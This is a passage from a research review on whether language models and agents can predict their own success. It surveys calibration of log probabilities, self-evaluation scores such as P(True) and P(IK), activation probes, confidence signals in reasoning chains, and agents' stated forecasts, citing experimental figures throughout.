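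Custers and Aslansefat's insurance system may be an example. Their network combines calibrated confidences for the stages of a workflow, and treats the final stage as successful only if the stages that feed into it are. A reviewing agent can send work back for revision, but the network omits these loops and uses only the final accepted version of each stage. With three different language models, the average estimate for the whole workflow was 0.73, 0.55 and 0.60, while 80%, 90% and 80% of the runs succeeded. The model with the lowest estimate had the highest success rate, but this means little with only ten runs per model on the original data. All three estimates were below the observed rate. Revision, dependence between the stages and poor calibration could each explain some of that gap.

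Whether a mistake can be repaired depends on the step. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. They also consider counting a step as successful if the task can still be completed after it. Repairable mistakes then count as successes, and multiplying the conditional probabilities works again without any further assumption about repairs. This also removes the troublesome version of the coin example, since an agent whose second step is bound to fail has already failed at the first. But nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still be completed, and estimating that is the same problem as before.

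The alternative target, used in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, is the success of the whole attempt given the history so far. This requires no definition of a successful step and no assumption about repairs. Lin and colleagues require such an estimate to be calibrated separately at each point in the run, because overestimates late in a run could otherwise cancel out underestimates early on.

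## Experiments on single answers: how well log probabilities separate right from wrong

Log probabilities are most likely to predict success when an answer is short, can be right in only one way, and already exists. Multiple-choice questions meet these conditions, and much of the evidence comes from them. The best-known early result is from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), which found that the base model's probabilities closely matched its success rates, and that the match was worse after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. GPT-4 was still far better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. On practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only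 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

Post-training could damage calibration by rewarding a model only for right answers. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A model trained to predict text has the lowest loss when it gives A 60% and B 40%. A model rewarded only for right answers does best by always choosing A. It then succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% if it kept to the 60–40 split. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

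Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, one trained to imitate example replies, and one trained further with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The third version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that, of the three training methods, only preference optimisation lacks a proper loss, meaning one that a model minimises by giving the true probabilities.

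Commercial models also give extreme probabilities. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%, according to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025). Because the scores are identical, GPT-4o Mini's raw confidence doesn't help find the errors among those 45.7%. Later training does not always worsen calibration, however. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that handle images as well as text, before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change.

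Users who have some questions with known answers can often correct inflated probabilities. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by one constant before the softmax. If two options have scores of 4 and 0, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.98. Dividing the scores by 4 lowers it to 0.73. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports one comparison in which temperature scaling fitted to known answers cut the ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%. With two options, the correction leaves the questions in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

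### Medical examinations and financial news

The quality of the ranking therefore matters more than the quality of the raw percentages. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing examination. They asked each model for the letter of the right answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then compared this stated confidence with the probability the model gave to the letter.

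The letter's probability had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in every model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, while that of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o. The confidence figures that the models stated hardly varied. They were typically between 90 and 100, and usually above 80 even when the answer was wrong.

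GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. The threshold that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones was a probability that rounds to 100%. Of the answers above it, 98% were correct, compared with 66% of those below it. These rates imply that about 72% of the answers were above the threshold, so a doctor who checked only the other 28% would review 87% of the errors. The figures probably overstate somewhat how well the threshold works, because the researchers appear to have chosen it using the same questions.

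The probabilities were much less reliable when read as percentages. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.11. A constant estimate of 89% would have scored 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.098, which is within that interval. Gemma 2-9b, a smaller model from Google, scored 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every answer a 50% chance. Its AUROC was still 0.74, so its probabilities could be used to rank its answers even though they were badly inflated.

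Bentegeac and colleagues also tried perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply. It did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone in every model. For Llama 3.1-70b, the AUROC was 0.77 with perplexity and 0.84 with the letter's probability. The reply followed a fixed template, so most of its tokens had nothing to do with medicine. The letter's probability was also less informative where the models had less knowledge. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

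Correct answers are noisier in finance because a share price responds to much besides one news item, which limits how accurate any prediction from that item can be. In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and counted a prediction as right if it matched the share's movement that day. They measured confidence by the entropy over the two possible answers. In the most confident fifth, 64.7% of the predictions were right, compared with about 51% in the least confident fifth, which is barely better than chance.

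Chen and colleagues then built portfolios that bought shares after overnight news the model rated good and bet against shares after news it rated bad. They compared the portfolios by Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its volatility. The ratio was 4.24 with all predictions and 5.15 with only the high-confidence ones. Returns from the low-confidence predictions were indistinguishable from zero. Selecting by stated confidence did not raise the average return and lowered the Sharpe ratio, even though the two kinds of confidence had a rank correlation of 0.74.

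One problem with stated confidence is that the model writes it after choosing an answer, and that choice depends partly on chance. Chen and colleagues repeated the same prompt for the same news items. When the software picked "A" (good news), the stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average than when it picked "B" (bad news), although the model had the same information both times. The entropy is unaffected because it describes the distribution before the software picks a token.

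Both studies show that log probabilities can usefully sort finished answers. They cannot show that a model can predict its success at a long task, because the model only read a question and wrote a letter or a word, after a few words of template in the medical study. The estimate came at almost the same time as the answer, so predicting success beforehand would have saved almost no computation. The estimate was still early enough for the portfolios, because it came before the next day's trading showed whether the answer was right.

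### Asking the model to check its answer

A single token's probability can also serve as a model's estimate that its whole answer is correct. Researchers can show the model the question and the answer it chose, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "True" as the next token. Kadavath and colleagues studied this kind of self-evaluation in 2022. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared it with two scores that need no second question.

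Phalod used five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters and scored the full text of each answer option instead of its letter. Each option got two scores, the sum and the average of its tokens' log probabilities. A softmax turned the options' scores into shares, and the largest share served as the confidence.

The two scores can give different answers and confidences. Suppose a two-token option has a total log probability of −2.0 and a six-token option has −4.2. The sum is higher for the short option, which gets a confidence of 0.90. The per-token averages are −1.0 and −0.7, so the average is higher for the long option, which gets a confidence of 0.57.

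The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set that tests reasoning and knowledge, and TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. These are the AUROCs with Phalod's default wording for the self-check:

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: sum | ARC: self-check | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: sum | TruthfulQA: self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
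| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

The self-check was clearly the best score for three of the models on ARC-Challenge, but it was never the best on TruthfulQA. TinyLlama's result of 0.363 is well below chance, which means it was more likely to rate its wrong answers as true than its right ones. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when checking its own answer. Phalod offers a similar explanation but notes that the two sets of questions differ in many other ways.

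A user who can tolerate errors in at most 10% of answers could keep 46% of Qwen-7B's answers on ARC-Challenge by relying on the self-check, 33% with the sum, and 1% with the average. On TruthfulQA the shares were 0.3%, 12% and 0.4%. The sum did better than the average on both benchmarks, although averaging is the usual remedy for differences in length.

The comparison has weaknesses. Phalod evaluated the sum on answers chosen by the sum, and the other two scores on answers chosen by the average, so the columns don't cover quite the same successes. The DeepSeek model is a reasoning model, but it had to choose without reasoning and got only 28% of the ARC questions right. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most of its successes were luck, which leaves little for any score to detect.

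### Length as a hidden variable

When answers vary in length, a score can have a high AUROC without detecting any errors. Suppose there are 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each group are correct. Ranking the short answers above the long ones then has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Suppose the software that marks the answers wrongly rejects ten of the 25 correct long ones. It now counts 25 short and 15 long answers as correct, and 25 short and 35 long ones as wrong, so the same ranking has an AUROC of 0.60. The total probability of a text falls with length, so the same marking errors would raise its AUROC too.

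*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* proves that shared biases of this sort distort AUROC, and tests how much they matter in practice using every combination of eight uncertainty measures and seven ways of marking answers, on four models and four sets of questions. Answer length did about as well as established uncertainty measures when the marking relied on overlapping words or on the similarity of numerical representations of the texts, but it came last when another language model did the marking.

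Human annotators marked 450 of the answers, and the language-model markers agreed with them most closely. The bias in these experiments therefore came from the marking errors. Random marking errors would do less harm, since they pull AUROCs towards 0.5 without favouring any measure. But if the same language model marks the answers and supplies the uncertainty estimate, its errors as a marker may match its errors as an estimator.

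Multiple-choice letters avoid these problems because they are all the same length and software can mark them exactly. The best measure for open-ended answers is less settled. Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods with five models on trivia, school mathematics and programming. The results depended on the type of task and on whether the model reasoned before answering. Two measures of agreement among several sampled answers did best overall, ahead of the methods that use the token probabilities of a single reply.

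### When the right answer is a matter of chance

Some prompts have many acceptable answers, each with a known theoretical probability. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten such prompts, including flipping a coin, rolling a die and spinning a roulette wheel, and sampled five replies to each. Every reply was a possible outcome, but the models' probabilities never matched the theoretical ones. Both models always answered "heads" for the coin, with a probability of practically 1, and always answered 4 for the die. GPT-4.1 gave the 4 a probability of 0.96 instead of one sixth, and this fell only to 0.92 when the prompt specified a fair die.

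The 0.96 is a reasonable estimate if the task is to name a possible result of a roll, because the model was certain to succeed. It is far too high if the task is to imitate a fair die, which the model did badly. Low probabilities can also mislead. GPT-4.1's roulette results were all valid, but their average probability was only 0.13 because many other results would have been valid too.

For the same reason, the probability a model gives the token "yes" when asked "Will it rain tomorrow?" is not necessarily its estimate of the chance of rain. The experiment used only ten prompts and few samples, but the gaps for the coin and the die are too large to be due to sampling error.

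### Confidence inside long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the probability of the final answer may reveal little about the work that led to it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, instead measure confidence throughout the reasoning. Their measure for one position is the negative average of the log probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

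C = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k)

The value is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the alternatives then have tiny probabilities. With k = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) notes that the measure describes how peaked the distribution is, and is not the log probability of the token the software picked.

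Averaging confidence over a whole chain of reasoning can hide a short breakdown in the middle. Fu and colleagues therefore average over a sliding window of up to 2,048 tokens and use the lowest window average, or the mean of the lowest tenth. Another score covers only the last 2,048 tokens. They generate many chains for one problem, drop those with low scores, and choose the answer by a vote among the rest, weighted by confidence.

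The gains were sometimes large. On HMMT 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 58.1% with a single chain and 69.6% with a majority vote of 512 chains. When only the tenth of the chains with the most confident endings voted, it scored 83.9%, about four more problems than with the majority vote. Weighting all 512 chains by their average confidence gave only 69.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from filtering the chains by their endings.

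The same filter lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 92.9% to 88.9% on the same problems. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's overconfidence on problems it gets wrong. The method only compares chains for the same problem, so it cannot detect when the model is unable to solve it. If all 512 chains are wrong, a vote among the most confident tenth still produces a wrong answer.

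Fu and colleagues also use the lowest windowed confidence to stop weak chains early, which cut the number of tokens by up to 84.7% compared with generating all 512 chains. The method makes this prediction during a run, but it must first generate 16 complete chains for the same problem to set the stopping threshold.

A later audit casts doubt on what the score measures. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters. The comparison was always between right and wrong chains for the same problem, so the difficulty of the problem could not influence it:

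| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could predict, the rest was no better than chance. This is mostly because the lowest value in a long series tends to be lower than the lowest value in a short one, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a given month. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly cancel this effect if confidence fluctuated at random from token to token, but confidence drifts slowly, so averaging doesn't remove the drifts.

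Mallappa checked this within single chains from the competition problems. As the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest windowed confidence fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which removes the slow drifts, it fell by only 0.15.

Here length is related to correctness itself, unlike in the experiments on marking. The software compared each final answer with a reference answer, and shorter chains were right more often. Length is therefore a legitimate predictor, but a user can count tokens without log probabilities.

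The audit does not disprove the gains that Fu and colleagues report. It used one small model, and on the competition problems a plain majority vote already reached 92.0%. Only 31 of those 200 problems had both right and wrong answers among their chains, so selecting chains could make little difference. But Fu and colleagues mainly compared their method with majority voting, so it is unclear how much of the gain they could have got just by preferring short chains.

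The two studies also differ on what a drop in confidence means. Fu and colleagues observed that confidence falls at words such as "wait" and "however", and that these drops lead to later errors. Mallappa found that confidence falls sharply at such words but recovers within about 50 tokens, and that this pattern is the same in right and wrong chains. Wrong chains contained somewhat more of these words, 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on the competition problems.

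A better score may still exist. Mallappa found that confidence fluctuated slightly more rapidly from token to token in wrong chains, and that length did not explain this. On the grade-school problems, a detector trained on such patterns kept an AUROC of 0.60 after length was controlled for, but this was too weak to improve the vote. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* describes a method intended to predict whether a chain is correct from its whole sequence of confidence values. The sequence also reveals the chain's length, so such a method needs the same control.

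### Training a model to state its confidence well

Stated confidence did badly in the medical and financial studies, but those models had not been specifically trained to state it. In *SAGE*, Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026) have a model answer each question repeatedly and measure how much the answers differ in meaning and in final result. They then train the model to state an uncertainty that matches this variation, applying the training only to the words that express uncertainty. The trained model includes the estimate in a single reply, so the user does not have to sample several.

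On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, Shi and colleagues' training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.551, when they simply asked the model for its confidence, to 0.031. The rank correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.13 to 0.62. On a set of mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.546 to 0.024, although an earlier training method ranked those answers slightly better.

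The training target contains no information about which answers are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would learn to express certainty about it. The method also has the model state its uncertainty after the answer, so the improved estimate is still available only after the run.

Training can also reward calibration against actual correctness, as Damani and colleagues (2025) propose. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence, it averages 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 points. If it always states 100% confidence, it averages 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The model scores highest when its stated confidence matches its chance of being right, and it still gains points for right answers. In the example with answers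 A and B, a model trained this way could always answer A and still state a confidence of 60%.

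## Experiments that read the model before it answers

In the experiments on single answers, the estimates come with the answer or after it. But a model does a good deal of computation while reading a question, and before the model writes anything, researchers can use the results to predict whether it will succeed.

### How a probe on the prompt works

A model's activations are the numbers it computes in each layer for each token. At the last token of the prompt they can carry information about the whole question, because the layers combine each token with the ones before it. A probe on the prompt uses them as follows:

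1. Run the model on a set of questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. For each question, record the activations of one layer at the last prompt token. This gives a list of several thousand numbers.
3. Train a small classifier to tell from these numbers which questions the model answered correctly.
4. For a new question, run only the prefill and apply the classifier to the activations.

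Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use a very simple classifier. They average the activations over the questions the model got right, giving μ_right, and over those it got wrong, giving μ_wrong. With w = μ_right − μ_wrong and μ as the midpoint between the two averages, a new question with activations h gets the score

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

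Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (4, 1) for right answers and (1, 5) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, −4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (3.5, 2) differs from the midpoint by (1, −1), so it scores (1 × 3 + (−1) × (−4)) / 5 = 1.4. The positive score means the question lies closer to the average for right answers. The score only ranks questions, and turning it into a percentage takes a further calibration step.

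This method avoids decoding an answer for each new instance. It still requires the prefill, but the model can continue from that pass if the user decides to go ahead. It also requires access to the activations, which outsiders don't have when a company keeps its model's weights private. Finally, somebody has to run the model in full on the training questions and mark the results, but only once. This may not take many questions. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, 160 gave robust results and 2,560 did as well as 48,540.

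### P(True) and P(IK)

Work on this idea in language models goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, which tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing one option with "none of the above" made them less accurate and less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the models judge one answer at a time.

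P(True), the self-check that Phalod later tested, is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, guessing the missing last word of a passage, grade-school mathematics problems and short programs.

P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 worked examples. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with mathematics and programs. P(True) requires a finished answer, so it is a reactive estimate.

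P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, and it can be estimated without generating an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added an output to the model for this probability and trained it at the last token of the question. Unlike a probe, which leaves the model unchanged, this training also adjusted the rest of the model, so the network that makes the estimate is not quite the one that gave the answers.

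The next table covers the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
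| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

When P(IK) was trained only on trivia, it ranked arithmetic problems very well, but the probabilities it gave them were far off. On the missing-word task, its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%, because it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Neither version was trained on the grade-school problems, so the rise from 0.624 to 0.752 in the last row suggests that more varied training helps with an unfamiliar subject.

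P(IK) also changed with other information in the prompt. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had included no such articles. Hints for mathematics problems also raised it, but wrong hints raised it less than correct ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

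A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different texts. On questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B got right, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. Each model's estimate therefore contains some information about that model, but the differences are only about six percentage points.

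They then trained each model to predict the other's results. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's successes, the AUROC was 0.872 when B made the predictions and 0.846 when A did. P(IK) therefore seems to measure mostly the difficulty of the question, which another model of similar ability can judge nearly as well. This matters little if the goal is only to predict whether the system will succeed, but it weakens the case for treating the estimate as self-knowledge.

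Kadavath and colleagues also measured the entropy of answers, using 200 samples for each question. On programming problems, entropy predicted correctness less well as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. P(IK) avoids this problem because it is trained on how many sampled answers are correct, however they are written.

### Transfer between subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained the difference-of-averages probe on TriviaQA and then applied it to other questions without retraining. One of the two competing methods was an assessor that used only a numerical representation of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The other asked the model beforehand how likely it was to answer correctly. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

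| Test questions | Probe | Text-based assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor was better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. The probe did better on unfamiliar questions, which suggests that the assessor had learned which trivia topics the models tend to get wrong, while the activations also reflected something that carries over to questions about birth years and cities. An assessor may do better with other inputs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) predicted success on new tasks better from ratings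 of each question's demands than from text representations like the ones this assessor used.

The individual scores make sense as a measure of confidence about facts. For one of the models, Mistral 7B, the correct birth years with the highest scores were those of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", mostly on questions with very low scores, even though the prompt required an answer. These replies counted as wrong.

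All three methods were close to chance on GSM8K, and training the probe on more TriviaQA data did not help. The models got only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems right, far below what such models usually score when they write out their working, so this result is probably weak evidence about problems that a model works through step by step.

The activations do not seem to contain one general signal of success. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained probes on the smaller datasets, and the directions w they found were mostly at right angles to one another. Such a probe may have learned a feature of its own dataset that correlates with success.

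*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found a similar pattern in activations recorded partway through a model's reasoning. In two models, probes trained on one task had average AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.67 on other tasks of the same type, and 0.65 and 0.62 on tasks of a different type. Transfer to and from arithmetic was weaker still.

### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

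Probes trained on mathematics do better on mathematics. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained separate probes for mathematics and for programming, and compared them with two predictors that use only the question's text: its length, and how often it contains particular words. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Model and task | Success rate | Probe | Word frequencies | Length |
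|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 53% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mathematics, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, programming | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
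| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Success means a correct single answer for the two Qwen models on mathematics, a correct majority vote of five answers for GPT-OSS-20B, and at least one working program out of five for programming. The probe usually did best, but length beat it in the second row and word frequencies beat it in the last. For programming, the wording of the problem alone can account for much of a high AUROC. The 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B is only 0.05 above the word-frequency score.

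The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, are the most relevant to long tasks. The more the model reasoned before answering, the less its activations beforehand revealed about whether it would succeed. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives a reason to expect this, since a model that has to work out an answer cannot predict it beforehand. But predicting success is easier than predicting the answer, just as a teacher can often tell that a pupil will fail a problem without knowing what the pupil will write.

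The size of the decline is uncertain. Each mathematics figure is an average over three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model got 28 of those right at the high setting, so one of the three scores averaged into the 0.64 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. A small neural network trained on the same activations scored 0.76 at this setting, but that figure has the same weakness.

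Better evidence comes from a set of competition problems with 2,975 test questions, where the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. The correlation for predictions based on word frequencies also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with activations. Once extra reasoning has removed the predictable failures, the remaining ones may be harder to predict by any method.

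The competition problems also had difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes on the model's activations predicted these ratings much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 for the ratings and 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. Even so, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

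Even imperfect probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose among five combinations of model and reasoning setting, picking for each question the one with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ × expected cost

where λ sets how much weight cost gets. On the MATH dataset, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting for about 70% less. The main figures count the cost of the output, but each model in the pool must also read the question before its probe can make a prediction. On GSM8K, the method simply chose one cheap model that was as accurate as the expensive ones, which takes no forecast for individual questions.

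A compromise is to read the model shortly after it begins reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied a probe after 48 tokens of reasoning, in a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Among 412 replies that had not yet stated an answer, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.641 for word frequencies in the same text. But a language model fine-tuned to read that text did about as well as the probe. Only 45 of the replies were wrong, so all these figures are imprecise.

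### Asking for a yes or no

Unlike all the probes so far, the method that Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) present in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* doesn't need marked results. They define query-level uncertainty as uncertainty about whether the model can answer a question, rather than about a particular answer. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately and instruct it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They then compute the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the end of the prompt, without having the model write the reply.

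The full method, Internal Confidence, repeats the calculation using activations from earlier layers and nearby tokens, then takes a weighted average of the results. The last layer and the last token have the most weight, and the weights fall quickly with distance from them.

Internal Confidence's average AUROC across two sets of factual questions and GSM8K was 0.60 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.64 for one with 8 billion and 0.67 for one with 14 billion. None of the competing methods used simple features such as the question's length, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this performance comes from the model's assessment of itself. On GSM8K, an ordinary entropy measure adapted to the question did better than Internal Confidence for the smallest model (0.64 against 0.54) and about equally well for the other two.

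Internal Confidence was much faster than methods that need an answer, with little loss of accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, it took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.668. The total probability of the written answer had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.685, but took 25.1 seconds. Semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds and had an AUROC of only 0.600. But Chen, de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally performs worse than those that use the answer.

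### What remains of the first objection

Zhou and colleagues' objection about level applies no better to these signals than to stated confidence. Researchers read a probe's input at one token but train the probe to predict whether the whole answer will be right. The probability of "Yes" likewise refers to the whole question.

Defenders of the objection could reply that a trained probe's output is not really the system's own estimate, because the probe learns from past results, as an assessor does, and only its input comes from the system. The yes-or-no method, Internal Confidence, is closer to a true self-estimate but performs worse. On TriviaQA, with versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and Internal Confidence had 0.69, though the two experiments used different prompts and test questions.

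"Incapable" is too strong for questions similar to those in the training data. On trivia, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had written a word. The claim that such estimates are unreliable is better supported when the subject changes, and the results for GPT-OSS-20B give it some support for long reasoning.

These experiments do not show whether an agent's activations can predict its success, because they all grade answers or programs written in response to a single prompt. To test this, one could run an agent on a few hundred tasks, record its activations after the first prompt, and label each task with its final outcome. Producing these labels would take far more work than labelling answers to trivia questions. The agent's success would also depend on its tools and environment, and Lin and colleagues point out that introspection on the model cannot estimate this source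 of uncertainty.

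## Experiments on agents that state their own chance of success

If token probabilities are too fine-grained to predict success on a whole task, one can ask the agent to estimate its chance of success directly. This takes one extra prompt and works with any system that answers in words. Whether it resolves the first objection depends on how reliable the agent's estimates are.

### Forecasts before the attempt

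Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama) to forecast their success on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, each of which requires writing one Python function. A model read the task and gave its chance of success as a percentage, then attempted the task separately. In the prompt, the researchers told the model not to solve the problem yet and warned that a later failure would be a very costly mistake.

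Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate, though most still ranked the tasks better than chance. Greater general ability, measured by the average score on four benchmarks, did not reliably improve these estimates. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

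Barkan and colleagues switched reasoning off so that the models could not solve a task in hidden reasoning before forecasting the result. They list this as a significant limitation because the results describe reasoning models in a weaker mode.

One can also restrict the model's reply. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026) asks GPT-OSS-120B for its chance of solving a mathematics problem, tells it that starting to solve the problem counts as failing the task, and limits the reply to 256 tokens. The limit is a more dependable safeguard than the instruction, which a model may not follow, but 256 tokens are still enough to work out an easy problem.

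The difficulty is smaller when a task requires tools, because a model cannot complete a repair in its hidden reasoning if it first has to find out what is in the files and how the program behaves.

### Before and after a long run

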